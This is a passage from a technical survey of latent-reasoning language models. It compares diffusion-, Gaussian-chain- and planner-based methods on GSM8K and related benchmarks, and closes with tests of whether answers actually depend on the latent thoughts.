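Kang and colleagues built the mathematical version of LaDiR on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They split each trace into sentences and encode every sentence as its own block of four or six vectors (the paper gives both figures). In the pencil problem, the first block might hold the multiplication and the second the subtraction. The prior generates the blocks in order:

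p(z|x_q) = ∏_b p(z⁽ᵇ⁾ | x_q, z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵇ⁻¹⁾).

Each vector can attend to all the others in its block and to those in earlier blocks, but not to those in later ones. The flow refines the vectors within a block together. After each block, a small classifier determines whether to start another or write the answer.

This gives long solutions more room, but each block needs its own run of denoising. The model can revise a sentence's thought while denoising it. Once the model moves on, that block is fixed, much as earlier tokens are in token-by-token writing. Larger blocks would allow more revision, but Kang and colleagues found them harder to generate. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.2% with one sentence per block to 78.4% with two and 72.0% with three.

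Training has two stages. In the first, the flow model learns to generate each block given the correct earlier blocks. At test time it has only the blocks it generated itself, so mistakes accumulate. In the second stage, the model generates its own blocks, using 10 denoising steps for each, and the gradient of the answer loss is passed back through those steps. Training still includes the flow-matching loss, to keep the thoughts near real codes. Accuracy on GSM8K was 84.8% with the second stage and 57.8% without it.

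To get varied solutions, LaDiR denoises several thoughts at once and pushes them apart. If d is the distance between thoughts z_i and z_j, and σ is the median distance in the batch, the push on z_i is

F(z_i) = Σ_j 2(1 − d²/σ²) · exp(−d²/σ²) · (z_i − z_j).

The repulsion is strongest early on and fades as the thoughts take shape. As printed, the formula pulls together pairs of thoughts that are farther apart than the median distance σ, because the factor 1 − d²/σ² is negative for them. With only two thoughts, σ equals the distance between them and the force is zero. *LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced σ² with 2σ², so that two thoughts do repel each other. In that follow-up, removing the repulsion lowered scores by 2 to 4 percentage points on three sets of programming problems. In the original paper, strong repulsion on Countdown produced more distinct solutions but lowered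 accuracy.

The autoencoder's decoder can turn a partly denoised thought into text, which gives some idea of what happens during denoising. In one Countdown example, LaDiR has to reach 81 from 43, 9, 54 and 25. A fifth of the way from noise to code, the thought decodes to 43+8=51, 54-24=30, 51+30=81. By the end, it decodes to the correct 43+9=52, 54-25=29, 52+29=81. The sequence of operations stays the same throughout while the numbers change.

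Kang and colleagues describe this as self-correction, but the flow may be approaching its target without checking any arithmetic, because a code slightly off the right one may decode to slightly wrong numbers. The example fits the idea that the plan is fixed in a thought before the details are, though it is only one example, and they selected it.

A wrong answer can come from a bad thought or from a good thought that the model wrote up badly. LaDi-RL, which uses one large block for the whole trace and trains with rewards, tries to separate these cases by drawing four thoughts per question and writing four texts from each. The average reward of a thought's texts trains the flow, and the differences between those texts train the writing.

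| Thoughts per question | Texts per thought | Accuracy on programming problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 68.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 77.1 |

With four texts in total, four different thoughts written up once each were more useful than one thought written up four times. The last row is harder to interpret because it uses 16 texts. Kang and colleagues do not compare it with 16 thoughts written up once each, which would show whether grouping the texts by thought matters or only the number of texts does.

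### Accurate codes can be hard to generate

Ouali and colleagues developed FLaRe by changing one part of this pipeline at a time. FLaRe encodes a whole trace as a single block, so it has only one thought to denoise. The researchers judged each version by its direct reading (the flow model's own answer) and its decoded reading (the answer in the decoded trace). The table shows some of the autoencoders they tried, all on GSM8K-Aug.

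| Code and decoder | Traces reproduced exactly (%) | Direct (%) | Decoded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 vectors of 512 numbers | 99.4 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| 16 vectors of 512 | 98.6 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| 8 vectors of 512 | 96.8 | 47.1 | 53.2 |
| 8 vectors of 256 | 93.7 | 42.7 | 48.1 |
| 8 of 512, no corruption in training | 99.8 | 43.8 | 49.4 |
| 8 of 512, smaller decoder, not fine-tuned | 95.3 | 37.2 | 43.4 |

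Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of the whole system's accuracy. Across 66 autoencoders, its correlation with decoded accuracy was −0.12. Reconstruction still matters, since a code that lost the numbers in a problem would be useless. A correlation near zero can also arise when accuracy peaks at a medium level of detail, as it does in the first four rows.

When the code grows to 32 vectors, the decoded reading and the direct reading both fall. The decoder can reproduce a real code of that size almost perfectly, so the thoughts themselves must have got worse.

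Guo and colleagues give a formula that helps explain this. Averaged over the training texts, the ELBO equals

E[log p(x|z)] − I(X; Z) − KL(q̄(z)‖p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction. The second, the mutual information, is the amount of information the codes carry about their texts. The third measures how much q̄, the distribution of all the codes taken together, differs from the prior. When the prior depends on the question, the same split holds for each question separately. A larger code can improve the first term slightly while making the other two much worse. When β is near zero, those two terms have almost no effect on the autoencoder's training, but they matter again when the flow has to generate the codes.

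*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (Cheng, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Its model denoises a vector for every token of a solution. A decoder could recover 99.2% of the tokens from codes taken from a late layer of a 4-billion-parameter model, but a flow model trained to generate those codes solved only 11.2% of GSM8K. Combining three layers in a code of the same size raised accuracy to 28.4%. Cheng suggests that the earlier layers may be easier to generate and help the model generate the later ones.

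Part of the drop at 32 vectors may also come from the training schedule. Ouali and colleagues note that larger codes need more of their training at high noise levels. If they trained every code size on the schedule that suits eight vectors, the 32-vector model was at a disadvantage.

They also made the codes less exact by corrupting them during the autoencoder's training. For half of the examples, they multiplied the code by 0.7 and added enough noise to restore its variance, so only about half of the variance still came from the trace. The decoder still had to recover the trace, which forced it to treat a whole region of codes as the same solution. The flow then only had to produce a code somewhere in that region.

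Together, the three corruptions reduced exact reconstruction by 3 points but raised both readings by 3 to 4 points. Replacing tokens in the encoder's input mattered most for decoded accuracy, which fell to 47.6% without it. LaDiR depended on such corruptions even more. Its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 84.2% to 68.3% without noise on the codes, and to 70.2% without replaced tokens.

The last row of the table shows that replacing a frozen decoder of 1 billion parameters with a fine-tuned one of 3 billion raised direct accuracy by almost 10 points, even though the decoder takes no part in a direct answer and affects it only by shaping the codes. Ouali and colleagues suggest that a stronger decoder can restore details by itself, so the encoder can leave them out and the flow has less to generate. If so, how much of a solution counts as "the thought" depends partly on how capable the decoder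 is.

### Encoding equations and writing prose

In its most direct test of separating the plan from the wording, FLaRe changes what the encoder reads. Each training question has one trace in equations and another that explains the same steps in prose. The code is the same size in every case.

| Encoder reads | Decoder learns to write | Direct (%) | Decoded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Prose | 40.9 | 44.7 |
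| Equations | Prose, given the question | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| Equations | Equations | 48.6 | 55.6 |
| Equations | Both | 50.7 | 61.3 |

Eight vectors were enough to reproduce 99.1% of the equation traces exactly, but only 43.8% of the prose traces. Leaving the wording out of the code raised direct accuracy by about 10 points. This is good evidence that wording takes up capacity and makes thoughts harder to generate.

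However, the first two rows differ in two ways. The second row uses equations as input, and its prose decoder also reads the question, while the first row's decoder has only the code. If the first row's decoder had also read the question, it could have found details such as pencils and boxes there, and the encoder might have learned to leave them out of the code without anyone removing them first. The comparison doesn't include that version, which would test whether a model can learn the separation by itself.

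The decoded reading in the second row is also hard to interpret because the decoder receives the question, and with 3 billion parameters it can probably solve part of the problem itself. The decoded reading is 13.5 points above the direct reading in that row and 7 points above it in the third row, where the decoder receives only the code.

The decoded figure in the last row may also be an error. An appendix gives 56.9% instead of 61.3% for what appears to be the same system, with identical reconstruction and direct accuracy. If 56.9% is correct, equations would still have an advantage over prose, but most of the decoded gain from teaching the decoder both formats would disappear.

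### What the flow learns from

Choosing t uniformly in training gave the worst results. FLaRe draws t from a distribution in which half of the values are below 0.12 and 95% are below about 0.34, so nearly all training examples are mostly noise. The example with two plans shows why this helps. On the path that starts from −2, z_t implies plan B with probability 0.99 by t = 0.6, and from there the model can predict the direction without the question. The model chooses a solution that fits the question before that point. A code with 4,096 numbers becomes recognisable even sooner, because every coordinate adds evidence.

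The flow also benefits from training on several solutions to each question. GSM8K-Aug has only one solution for almost every question, so the flow could learn to map all noise for a question to the same code. Ouali and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions per question and kept the about 216,000 that were correct and new. For the pencil problem, one of these might be 2*12=24, 12-5=7, 24+7=31.

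| Added to GSM8K-Aug | Direct (%) | Decoded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| New solutions to the same questions | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| New questions of the same kind | 51.7 | 58.5 |
| Competition-style questions | 46.3 | 52.8 |

The first two additions are similar in size, so the advantage of new solutions doesn't come just from having more text. But that advantage is small. With 1,319 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and Ouali and colleagues list a single training seed. Many of FLaRe's design choices add 2 or 3 points, so the evidence for any one of them is weaker than for the large effects of code size and encoder input.

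### What the gap between the two readings measures

The decoded reading is usually several points higher than the direct one, and Ouali and colleagues interpret the gap as a mismatch between generated thoughts and real codes, which the decoder can partly correct. Their comparison of what the model reads while learning to answer supports this:

| The model learns to answer from | Direct (%) | Decoded (%) |
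|---|---|---|
| Exact codes | 45.7 | 57.2 |
| Codes with a little noise | 46.1 | 58.0 |
| Its own one-step predictions | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Half noisy codes, half predictions | 53.3 | 57.3 |

Here a one-step prediction is the model's estimate of the finished code from some point along the path. Decoded accuracy hardly changes from row to row, so the thoughts are about equally good in all of them. Training on imperfect thoughts makes the model better at reading them, and the gap shrinks from 11.5 points to 4.0.

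But differences other than error tolerance also contribute to the gap between the two readings. The decoder has three times as many parameters as the flow model and writes out intermediate results before the answer. The flow model doesn't write out intermediate results, but it receives the question as input and can compute part of the answer from it.

It can even change sign. After the first stage of training, Ouali and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps:

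| Steps | Direct (%) | Decoded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3 | 40.6 |
| 20 | 55.3 | 61.3 |

With one step, the direct reading is ahead by almost 15 points. As in the two-plan example, an ideal flow model would take any noise to the same point in one step. That point is the average code for the question, or an exaggerated version of it if guidance is used. It blends the possible solutions, so it often decodes into a wrong trace.

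The flow model, however, was trained on such predictions and answers as well from them as from finished thoughts. At this stage, drawing one definite thought from the prior did not improve direct accuracy over using a nearly deterministic blend. The one-step version of FLaRe therefore resembles CODI more than a model that samples a plan and follows it. The decoded reading does depend on a definite thought, and it improves by more than 20 points as further steps produce one.

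### Training on its own thoughts

FLaRe's second stage tries to close the remaining gap with 100,000 new questions that have answers but no traces. Training alternates between two activities:

1. For each of 1,024 questions, the model draws eight thoughts, and the decoder writes each one out as equations. If the final number is right, the encoder turns the trace back into a code, which becomes a new target for the flow.
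2. For the next 16 updates, the model trains on these targets and on some of the old data. It also generates fresh thoughts in 10 steps and answers from them, and the gradient of the answer loss passes back through all 10.

Ouali and colleagues make the eight starting points dependent by shifting and rescaling them so that they add up to zero, though each is still a standard Gaussian draw by itself. In a trial with 16 thoughts per question, this raised the median number of different traces from one to two, while the share of correct thoughts stayed at 93.1%.

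| Version | Direct (%) | Decoded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second stage | 55.3 | 61.3 |
| Full second stage | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| Without the answer loss | 55.1 | 60.7 |
| Answer loss not passed back into the thought | 56.8 | 60.0 |
| Without the new targets | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| New targets with no check of the answer | 57.1 | 60.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the answer loss. Removing all the new targets lowers direct accuracy by only 0.1 points, and one correct trace per question works about as well as several. Verified thoughts therefore add little as examples for the flow to imitate. Training on unverified thoughts lowers accuracy by 2 points, so the check is useful mainly for keeping bad targets out.

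The check covers only the last number. For the pencil problem, a thought that decodes to 3*10=30 followed by 30+1=31 would pass, and the encoder would turn it into a target. The answer loss doesn't depend on the steps either, so it rewards any thought from which the model can produce 31, even one that no longer decodes to a sound solution. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since the decoded reading did not fall in the full second stage. But most of the gain in direct accuracy came from making thoughts easier for the model to use rather than from finding better solutions.

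## Chains of latent thoughts, one for each reasoning step

A model with one thought per question must determine the whole solution before the decoder writes any of it. A chain of thoughts z₁, z₂, … gives each step its own vector, which can depend on earlier thoughts, much as each denoised block in LaDiR depends on earlier blocks. Most of the models below compute a mean and variance for the next thought in one network pass, then sample the thought from that Gaussian instead of denoising it.

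### The ELBO for a chain

Split the written solution into steps s₁ to s_K, with the answer as the last one. Let hₖ stand for the history before step k, meaning the question and the thoughts z₁ to zₖ₋₁. The model gives the solution the probability

p(s₁, …, s_K | x_q) = ∫ ∏ₖ p(zₖ | hₖ) · p(sₖ | hₖ, zₖ) dz₁ … dz_K.

In training, an encoder can use the solution to propose thoughts. The KL divergence between two chains is the sum of the divergences at each link, averaged over the thoughts before it, so the bound also splits into steps:

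log p(s₁, …, s_K | x_q) ≥ Σₖ E_q[log p(sₖ | hₖ, zₖ) − KL(q(zₖ | hₖ, s₁, …, s_K) ‖ p(zₖ | hₖ))].

A chain can represent distinct plans even though each link is Gaussian. In the earlier example, plan A has probability 0.8 and code 1, and plan B has code −1. The single Gaussian that fits these codes best has mean 0.6 and variance 0.64, so most of its draws are close to neither code. With two links, a standard Gaussian draw z₁ can determine the plan by setting the mean of z₂ to 1 if z₁ is above −0.84, which happens with probability 0.8, and to −1 otherwise.

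The difficulty is that q depends on the solution, but the prior doesn't. If the encoder stores "31" in z₁, the decoder can learn to copy the number instead of subtracting. At test time, the prior would then have to produce a thought containing 31 from the question alone.

The ELBO does penalize copying the answer into z₁. Suppose the prior and the decoder each assign the correct answer probability 0.4. If z₁ leaves the answer out, the reconstruction loss rises by −log 0.4, or 0.92. If z₁ contains the answer, the KL term rises by 0.92 instead, so the total loss is the same. If the decoder is better at arithmetic than the prior, the ELBO favours leaving the answer out. But if the KL term has a tenth of its usual weight, storing the answer adds only 0.09 to the loss, and training strongly favours copying.

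The history hₖ also differs, since its thoughts are drawn from q in training and from the prior at test time. Mistakes can therefore accumulate, as they did after LaDiR's first training stage.

### MARCoS: a random choice before each step

Liu and colleagues built MARCoS from four networks of about 0.5 billion parameters each. The first reads the question, the second updates the thought (a set of 110 vectors) once per step, and the third translates 100 of those vectors into the text of the step. The fourth is an encoder used only in training. The text never feeds back into the thought, so the model can skip writing the intermediate steps. For simplicity, they fixed the number of steps at three.

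Before each update, a small predictor network takes the question and the current thought and outputs a Gaussian for a random variable Rₖ. The model samples Rₖ and computes the next thought as a fixed function of the question, the current thought and Rₖ. This resembles the transport map U, with fresh noise drawn at every step from a distribution that depends on the question.

During training, Rₖ comes from the encoder, which reads the correct step. If the vectors have the usual width for a network of this kind, Rₖ has 14,336 numbers, far more than are needed to store a short equation. Liu and colleagues expected the encoder to pass the step's content straight to the output, so they added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in Rₖ, which pushes most of the values to zero. The penalty's weight rises by 1% after each batch in which Rₖ is less sparse than a set target, and falls by 1% otherwise.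 Fixed penalty weights lowered GSM8K accuracy from 24.1% to about 21%.

They also split training into two phases. The first trains everything except the predictor, using only the fit and the sparsity penalty. The second trains only the predictor, minimising the KL term so that it matches the encoder's distribution as closely as it can. This prevents the two distributions from collapsing together, but the KL term never restrains the encoder, so only the sparsity penalty limits what the encoder stores.

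The division worked cleanly on an artificial task in which the model had to pick a random digit at each step and add it to every number in a list. Each digit came to activate its own coordinate of Rₖ, regardless of the list. When Liu and colleagues switched the active coordinate by hand, the model added the digit matching the new coordinate and got every later step right.

In a harder task, the model had to divide ten numbers into random pairs and replace each pair with its sum and difference. MARCoS scored 71.2% and an ordinary Transformer scored 58.9%. The pairing doesn't seem to appear in the output, so the Transformer had to keep ten numbers consistent with a choice it had never written down. This is good evidence that sampling a choice before writing can help when the choice affects the whole step.

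The results on word problems are weaker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained from random weights on GSM8K-Aug.

| Training text | Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Written chain-of-thought | 20.3 | 27.9 | 41.5 |
| Equations | MARCoS | 24.1 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| Equations | MARCoS without Rₖ | 24.0 | 26.9 | 42.2 |
| Prose | Written chain-of-thought | 13.3 | 23.3 | 25.2 |
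| Prose | MARCoS | 18.0 | 24.4 | 23.7 |
| Prose | MARCoS without Rₖ | 16.1 | 20.3 | 16.7 |

Removing the random variable makes almost no difference when the reasoning steps are equations, so the gain on GSM8K comes from the rest of the design. Removing it matters more when the steps are written in prose. Liu and colleagues attribute this to prose varying in length and format, while equations vary little.

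Their experiments on the prose model support this explanation. Raising four related coordinates of Rₖ made solutions 45% longer on average and almost eliminated the marker before the final answer, with little effect on accuracy. Another coordinate determined whether the model wrote "4" or "4 pens", and another whether it wrote a fraction or a decimal. A few groups of coordinates did affect the reasoning, by merging two steps into one.

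In MARCoS, the random variable holds much of the wording, while the deterministic part of the thought does the calculation. This is nearly the reverse of the division Kong and colleagues had in mind, but it follows from the training. The sparsity penalty pushes the encoder to store only what the model can't infer from the question, which is mostly style when a word problem has one standard solution.

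Liu and colleagues left out Rₖ when they started from pretrained weights, because ordinary pretraining does not include such an input. The pretrained versions scored much higher, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reaching 56.5% on GSM8K. The best results for MARCoS therefore come from a model with no randomness in its thoughts.

### ReGuLaR: images of the written steps as targets

One way to close the gap is to draw thoughts during training without using the solution, as at test time. In *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model outputs a mean and variance for the next thought, draws the thought from that distribution, and feeds it back as the next input. The model repeats this until it generates an end marker, then writes the answer. It follows the same procedure in training and at test time.

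The solution enters only through a penalty. The method renders each sentence of the trace as an image and runs it through a frozen vision network designed to read dense text. A small trainable network converts the result into a target vector ẑₖ. If the model's Gaussian for zₖ has mean μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the penalty is, up to a constant,

½ Σ [(μ − ẑₖ)² + σ² − log σ²].

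This is the KL divergence from the model's Gaussian to one centred on ẑₖ with variance 1. Any encoder that summarises the sentence could supply the target, since the formula doesn't require an image. The model doesn't need the images or the vision network at test time.

Wang and colleagues call the model's own distribution the "posterior" and the image-based one the "prior", the reverse of the usage here. Their derivation begins with a lower bound on each token's probability, in which the target may depend only on earlier tokens in the sentence. But the method computes the target from the whole sentence, including the token the model is predicting. They make this change to save computation and keep the target stable, but the objective is no longer a bound on the likelihood.

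When thoughts are drawn without access to the solution, training also favours thoughts whose random part has no effect on the plan. Suppose 80% of solutions use plan A and 20% use plan B, drawn thoughts encode the plans in the same proportions, and the decoder follows the encoded plan 99% of the time. Because each thought is drawn independently of the training solution, their plans disagree in 32% of cases, and the average log-probability of the correct plan is −1.48. A decoder that ignores the thought and assigns the plans probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 scores −0.50. An encoder that reads the solution avoids this problem because it can match the thought to the plan.

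On GSM8K, ReGuLaR scored 34.9% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using an average of 3.7 thoughts. CoLaR, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 26.6% with 5.6 thoughts. It compresses the embeddings of several consecutive tokens into one vector and learns to predict that vector. Wang and colleagues also tried putting the whole trace into one image and one thought, which scored 20.2% on the prose version of the data, against 18.7% for CoLaR with 13 thoughts. On the harder MATH problems, the single-thought version scored only 13.9%, even with an 8-billion-parameter model.

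### Latent Thought Flow: chains sampled in proportion to a reward

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, also draw every thought from the question and the earlier thoughts alone, but use the answer to score complete chains. At each point the model stops with probability πₜ or draws another Gaussian thought. A chain of T thoughts then has the density

[∏ₜ (1 − πₜ) · p(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁)] · π_T,

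where the product runs from t = 0 to T − 1. Its reward is

R = (C + L) · exp(−λT),

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, L is the model's average probability per token for the right answer (a geometric mean), and λ sets the cost of each thought.

The aim is to sample chains in proportion to their reward rather than always to take the best one. Methods with this aim are called generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Zou and colleagues use the fact that the model can stop after any thought and receive a reward Rₜ. If the sampling is in the right proportions, then for every pair of neighbouring points in a chain,

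(Rₜ / πₜ) · (1 − πₜ) · p(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁) = Rₜ₊₁ / πₜ₊₁.

Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, and does the same for points further apart.

In the pencil problem, suppose the model can stop after one thought or two, and only one second thought is possible. After one thought it has usually found only the total, so C + L averages 0.2. After two it averages 1.5. If λ is 0.1, the rewards are 0.18 and 1.23, and the balanced probability of stopping after the first thought is 0.18 / 1.41, or 13%. A method that maximised the reward would always continue to the second. Sampling chains in proportion to reward keeps several good ones available, but also gives bad ones some probability.

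Unlike the loss in ReGuLaR, the reward doesn't penalise a thought for following a different plan from the written solution. Counting two full boxes and adding the 7 good pencils earns as much as multiplying and subtracting, provided the answer is 31 and the chain isn't longer. Early in training, when random thoughts rarely mean anything, a separate loss uses written traces to keep the thoughts in a sensible region, and its influence fades as training continues.

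The formula has a scaling problem in high dimensions. If each thought has the full width of the small Llama model, 2,048 numbers, the log-density of a Gaussian draw varies by about 32 from one draw to the next, while the log-reward of a right answer might exceed that of a wrong one by only 2 or 3. Unless the program rescales the density, this variation will outweigh the reward in any single comparison.

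Zou and colleagues report 37.1% on GSM8K with 3.3 thoughts on average, compared with 34.6% for ReGuLaR. Maximising the reward with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, gave 25.9% with 13.2 thoughts. That length is surprising, because a successful GRPO run should have shortened the chains if it had the same penalty for long ones. The lower score may therefore reflect problems with that run more than the difference between maximising reward and sampling in proportion to it. An older GFlowNet objective, which balances only complete chains, reached 35.8% with 8.0 thoughts. These figures use one chain per question, so they don't measure the variety that sampling in proportion to reward is meant to preserve.

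The comparisons with older methods are less reliable. Both ReGuLaR and Latent Thought Flow use the same Llama model and training problems as the pretrained version of MARCoS, but the GSM8K scores for the older methods differ greatly between papers:

| Method | In Zou and colleagues (%) | In Liu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 15.7 | 61.6 |
| CODI | 13.3 | 55.6 |
| Coconut | 20.5 | 45.3 |
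| CoLaR | 26.6 | 40.1 |
| ReGuLaR | 34.6 | not tested |
| Latent Thought Flow | 37.1 | not tested |
| MARCoS without Rₖ | not tested | 56.5 |

The best score in the left column is lower than every score in the right one. Wang and colleagues ran the older methods inside CoLaR's code, where CODI may not have trained properly, and Zou and colleagues report the same 13.3% for CODI. Their written chain-of-thought traces average 120 tokens, about six times the length of a GSM8K-Aug equation trace, so the chain-of-thought model was probably not writing the equations that the others learned from. Latent Thought Flow's gain over ReGuLaR may still be real, since the two methods are closely related, but there is little support for the claim that either one beats written reasoning on GSM8K.

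### A second KL term to hold the posterior back

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning*, keep an encoder that uses the answer and try to limit what it stores. Their 7-billion-parameter model answers questions about images, inserting eight latent vectors of 512 numbers each before its answer. The same network gives the posterior when its input includes the correct answer and the prior when it doesn't.

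They call the problem "answer leakage". If the posterior is fixed, the Gaussian prior that minimises the KL term has a mean equal to the posterior mean averaged over the question's possible answers. Any shift the answer causes in the posterior therefore passes, on average, into the prior. In the pencil problem, if the prior can't distinguish between the answers 31 and 41, its mean falls between the two thoughts, which is the midpoint problem again.

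Their method, AMVL, trains with the answer loss and two KL terms:

answer loss + β · KL(q‖p) + γ · KL(p‖q).

The forward term, KL(q‖p), changes only the prior. The reverse term, KL(p‖q), changes only the posterior. For Gaussians with means μ_p and μ_q and variances σ_p² and σ_q², the reverse term is

½ Σ [σ_p²/σ_q² + (μ_p − μ_q)²/σ_q² − 1 + log(σ_q²/σ_p²)].

Both main parts of the reverse KL term have the posterior's variance in the denominator, so the term becomes very large when the posterior is narrow and centered away from the prior's mean. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the posterior has mean 1 and variance 1, both KL terms equal 0.5. Reducing the posterior's variance to 0.04 raises the forward term to 1.6 and the reverse term to 22.9. A posterior has to be narrow to store an exact answer, so the reverse term heavily penalizes storing one.

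Li and colleagues also derive how much the reverse term helps in a simplified model. If α measures how far the answer shifts the posterior, then

α with the reverse term = α without it / (1 + cγ/σ²),

where c is a positive constant and σ² is the posterior's variance in the direction of the shift. The derivation assumes that training responds linearly to small changes and that the prior is already nearly correct. It also assumes that the ideal thought is the part of the posterior that doesn't depend on the answer. This last assumption is debatable, because a prior that could compute 31 from the question would be useful, even though the thought would then contain the answer.

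The argument that the ELBO alone doesn't close the gap also needs qualifying. In the ordinary ELBO, KL(q‖p) pulls the prior and posterior towards each other. AMVL stops this term from pulling the posterior towards the prior and adds the reverse term to do that instead. Li and colleagues' main comparison removes the reverse term but, by their definition, keeps the block, so it doesn't test the ordinary ELBO.

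The table shows accuracy on three tests of fine visual detail, and the average distance between the means of the prior and posterior.

| Training | V* (%) | HRBench4K (%) | HRBench8K (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss only | 81.2 | 70.5 | 67.4 | 16.9 |
| With forward term | 82.7 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 5.7 |
| With reverse term | 82.2 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 3.7 |
| With both | 84.3 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 5.4 |

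Adding the reverse term to the forward one raises the scores by 1.6, 0 and 0.8 points. The 1.6-point gain is on V*, which has 191 questions, so it amounts to three questions. Updating the terms in the opposite order lowered the V* score to 80.6%, a larger change than adding the reverse term made. The reverse term may help, but these differences are too small to show that it does.

The first row also suggests that the gap between training and test-time thoughts matters less here than the theory implies. Without any KL term, the thoughts at test time are far from the training thoughts and point in unrelated directions, yet average accuracy is only 2 points below the full method. Average accuracy on the three tests was 69.4% before this training, 73.0% with the answer loss alone, and 75.0% with AMVL, so 3.6 of the 5.6 points of improvement came without either KL term.

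AMVL's latent vectors also barely form a chain. The eight vectors are independent given the question, so the value sampled for the first can't influence the second. The main results use only the prior's mean, not samples. Sampling from the full prior lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points on these tests.

### PLaT: a planner with no prior

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes PLaT, which generates latent thoughts without a probability model over them. A planner, built from a pretrained language model, computes the first latent vector from the question and feeds each vector back in to get the next. A separate decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. The decoder receives neither the question nor the text it has already written, and the planner receives no text from the decoder. Generation stops once the decoded text contains "The answer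 is:" and a complete answer.

Training minimizes a single loss, the negative log-probability of the correct text given the latent vectors. No encoder reads the solution, so the planner has the same information in training as at test time. Segments need not match reasoning steps, so the method also works on solutions that nobody has divided into steps. Using complete reasoning steps as segments gave similar accuracy.

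PLaT shows that a system can separate planning from wording without a distribution over thoughts. The separation comes from what each network receives as input. MARCoS without its random variable has much the same structure, and it also lost almost no performance on equations.

But PLaT can't sample a different plan. A question always leads to the same latent vectors, and all the variety comes from the decoder. The probability of a solution is therefore

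p(s₁, …, s_N | x_q) = ∏ₖ p(sₖ | zₖ), with every zₖ fixed by the question.

This makes the segments independent of one another. Suppose plan A starts with 3*12=36 and continues with 36-5=31, while plan B starts with 2*12=24 and continues with 24+7=31, with one equation per segment. If the planner's vectors give plan A a probability of 0.8 in both segments, the decoder mixes the two plans in 32% of samples. For example, it might write 2*12=24 followed by 36-5=31. Neither a model that samples one plan for both segments nor a good token-by-token model that conditions on its first equation would do this.

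The final answer is another independent segment, so sampling PLaT many times may produce different answers without different lines of reasoning leading to them. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten texts from each latent vector, they found about 4.6 distinct ones, of which 4.3 were compatible with the reference solution. They similarly warn that the different texts don't establish different solution strategies.

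Independent sampling may also be one reason why PLaT scores lower than CODI with a single sample. On GSM8K with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, PLaT reaches 36.2% and CODI 54.6%, though PLaT scores higher than CODI with many samples. Giving the decoder access to the earlier latent vectors raised PLaT's single-sample score only to 38.5%. Those vectors are the same in every sample, so they contain no information about which equation the decoder has just written.

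Without a prior, PLaT also has no measure of how plausible a thought is. Gradient steps could still fit its latent vectors to a question or a draft solution, but no KL term would keep them near the vectors that the decoder can handle. PLaT also lacks a distribution from which to sample several different plans. LaDi-RL's results on programming problems suggest that such sampling can help, but GSM8K-Aug is poorly suited to testing for this benefit because nearly every question has only one solution.

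## Whether the answer depends on the thought and whether people can read it

When FLaRe answers the pencil problem directly, the network that writes "31" receives both the thought z and the question x_q. Its answer has the distribution p(a | x_q, z), which need not depend on z. If the network has learned to answer such problems from the question alone, it will write 31 whatever z contains. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out that an answer can look plausible even when the thought has lost part of the problem, because the network still has the question.

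A correct answer can't show that the model used its thought. To test that, researchers have to change the thought and see whether the answer changes.

### Removing the thoughts

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe made Coconut and CODI answer before finishing their latent thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models rarely needed any thoughts to reach the answer they gave with all six. Models with written chain-of-thought needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning tokens.

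Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer directly, after latent thoughts, or after written steps. On the logic puzzles, latent thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering directly. Even on GSM8K, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9, while written steps beat latent thoughts by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Much of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from training on written solutions rather than from the latent thoughts.

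Removing thoughts from a model that has always had them gives different results. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues did this with GPT-2. On GSM8K, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. On ProsQA, neither changed by more than 0.2 points. A Coconut variant trained with examples from other stages mixed in improved on GSM8K from 30.8% to 39.1% when its thoughts were removed.

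The drop in performance when a model's thoughts are removed can overstate how much the model uses them, because it may have had no practice at answering without them. A small or absent drop can also be misleading, since the model may have a second route to the answer that takes over when the thoughts are missing. Aswal and colleagues found signs of this on ProsQA, where removing Coconut's thoughts had almost no effect, but greatly amplifying the parts of them that most affected the loss changed the model's answers.

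### The twin test

Ouali and colleagues avoid both problems by swapping the thought for another sensible one. They give each question a twin in which one number is different. A twin of the pencil problem might have 4 boxes instead of 3, so its solution is 4*12=48 followed by 48-5=43. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the twin and save its thought.
2. Run the model on the original question, with the twin's thought in place of its own.
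3. Look at the answer. If it is 43, the answer followed the thought. If it is 31, the model kept the original answer. Any other number counts as neither.

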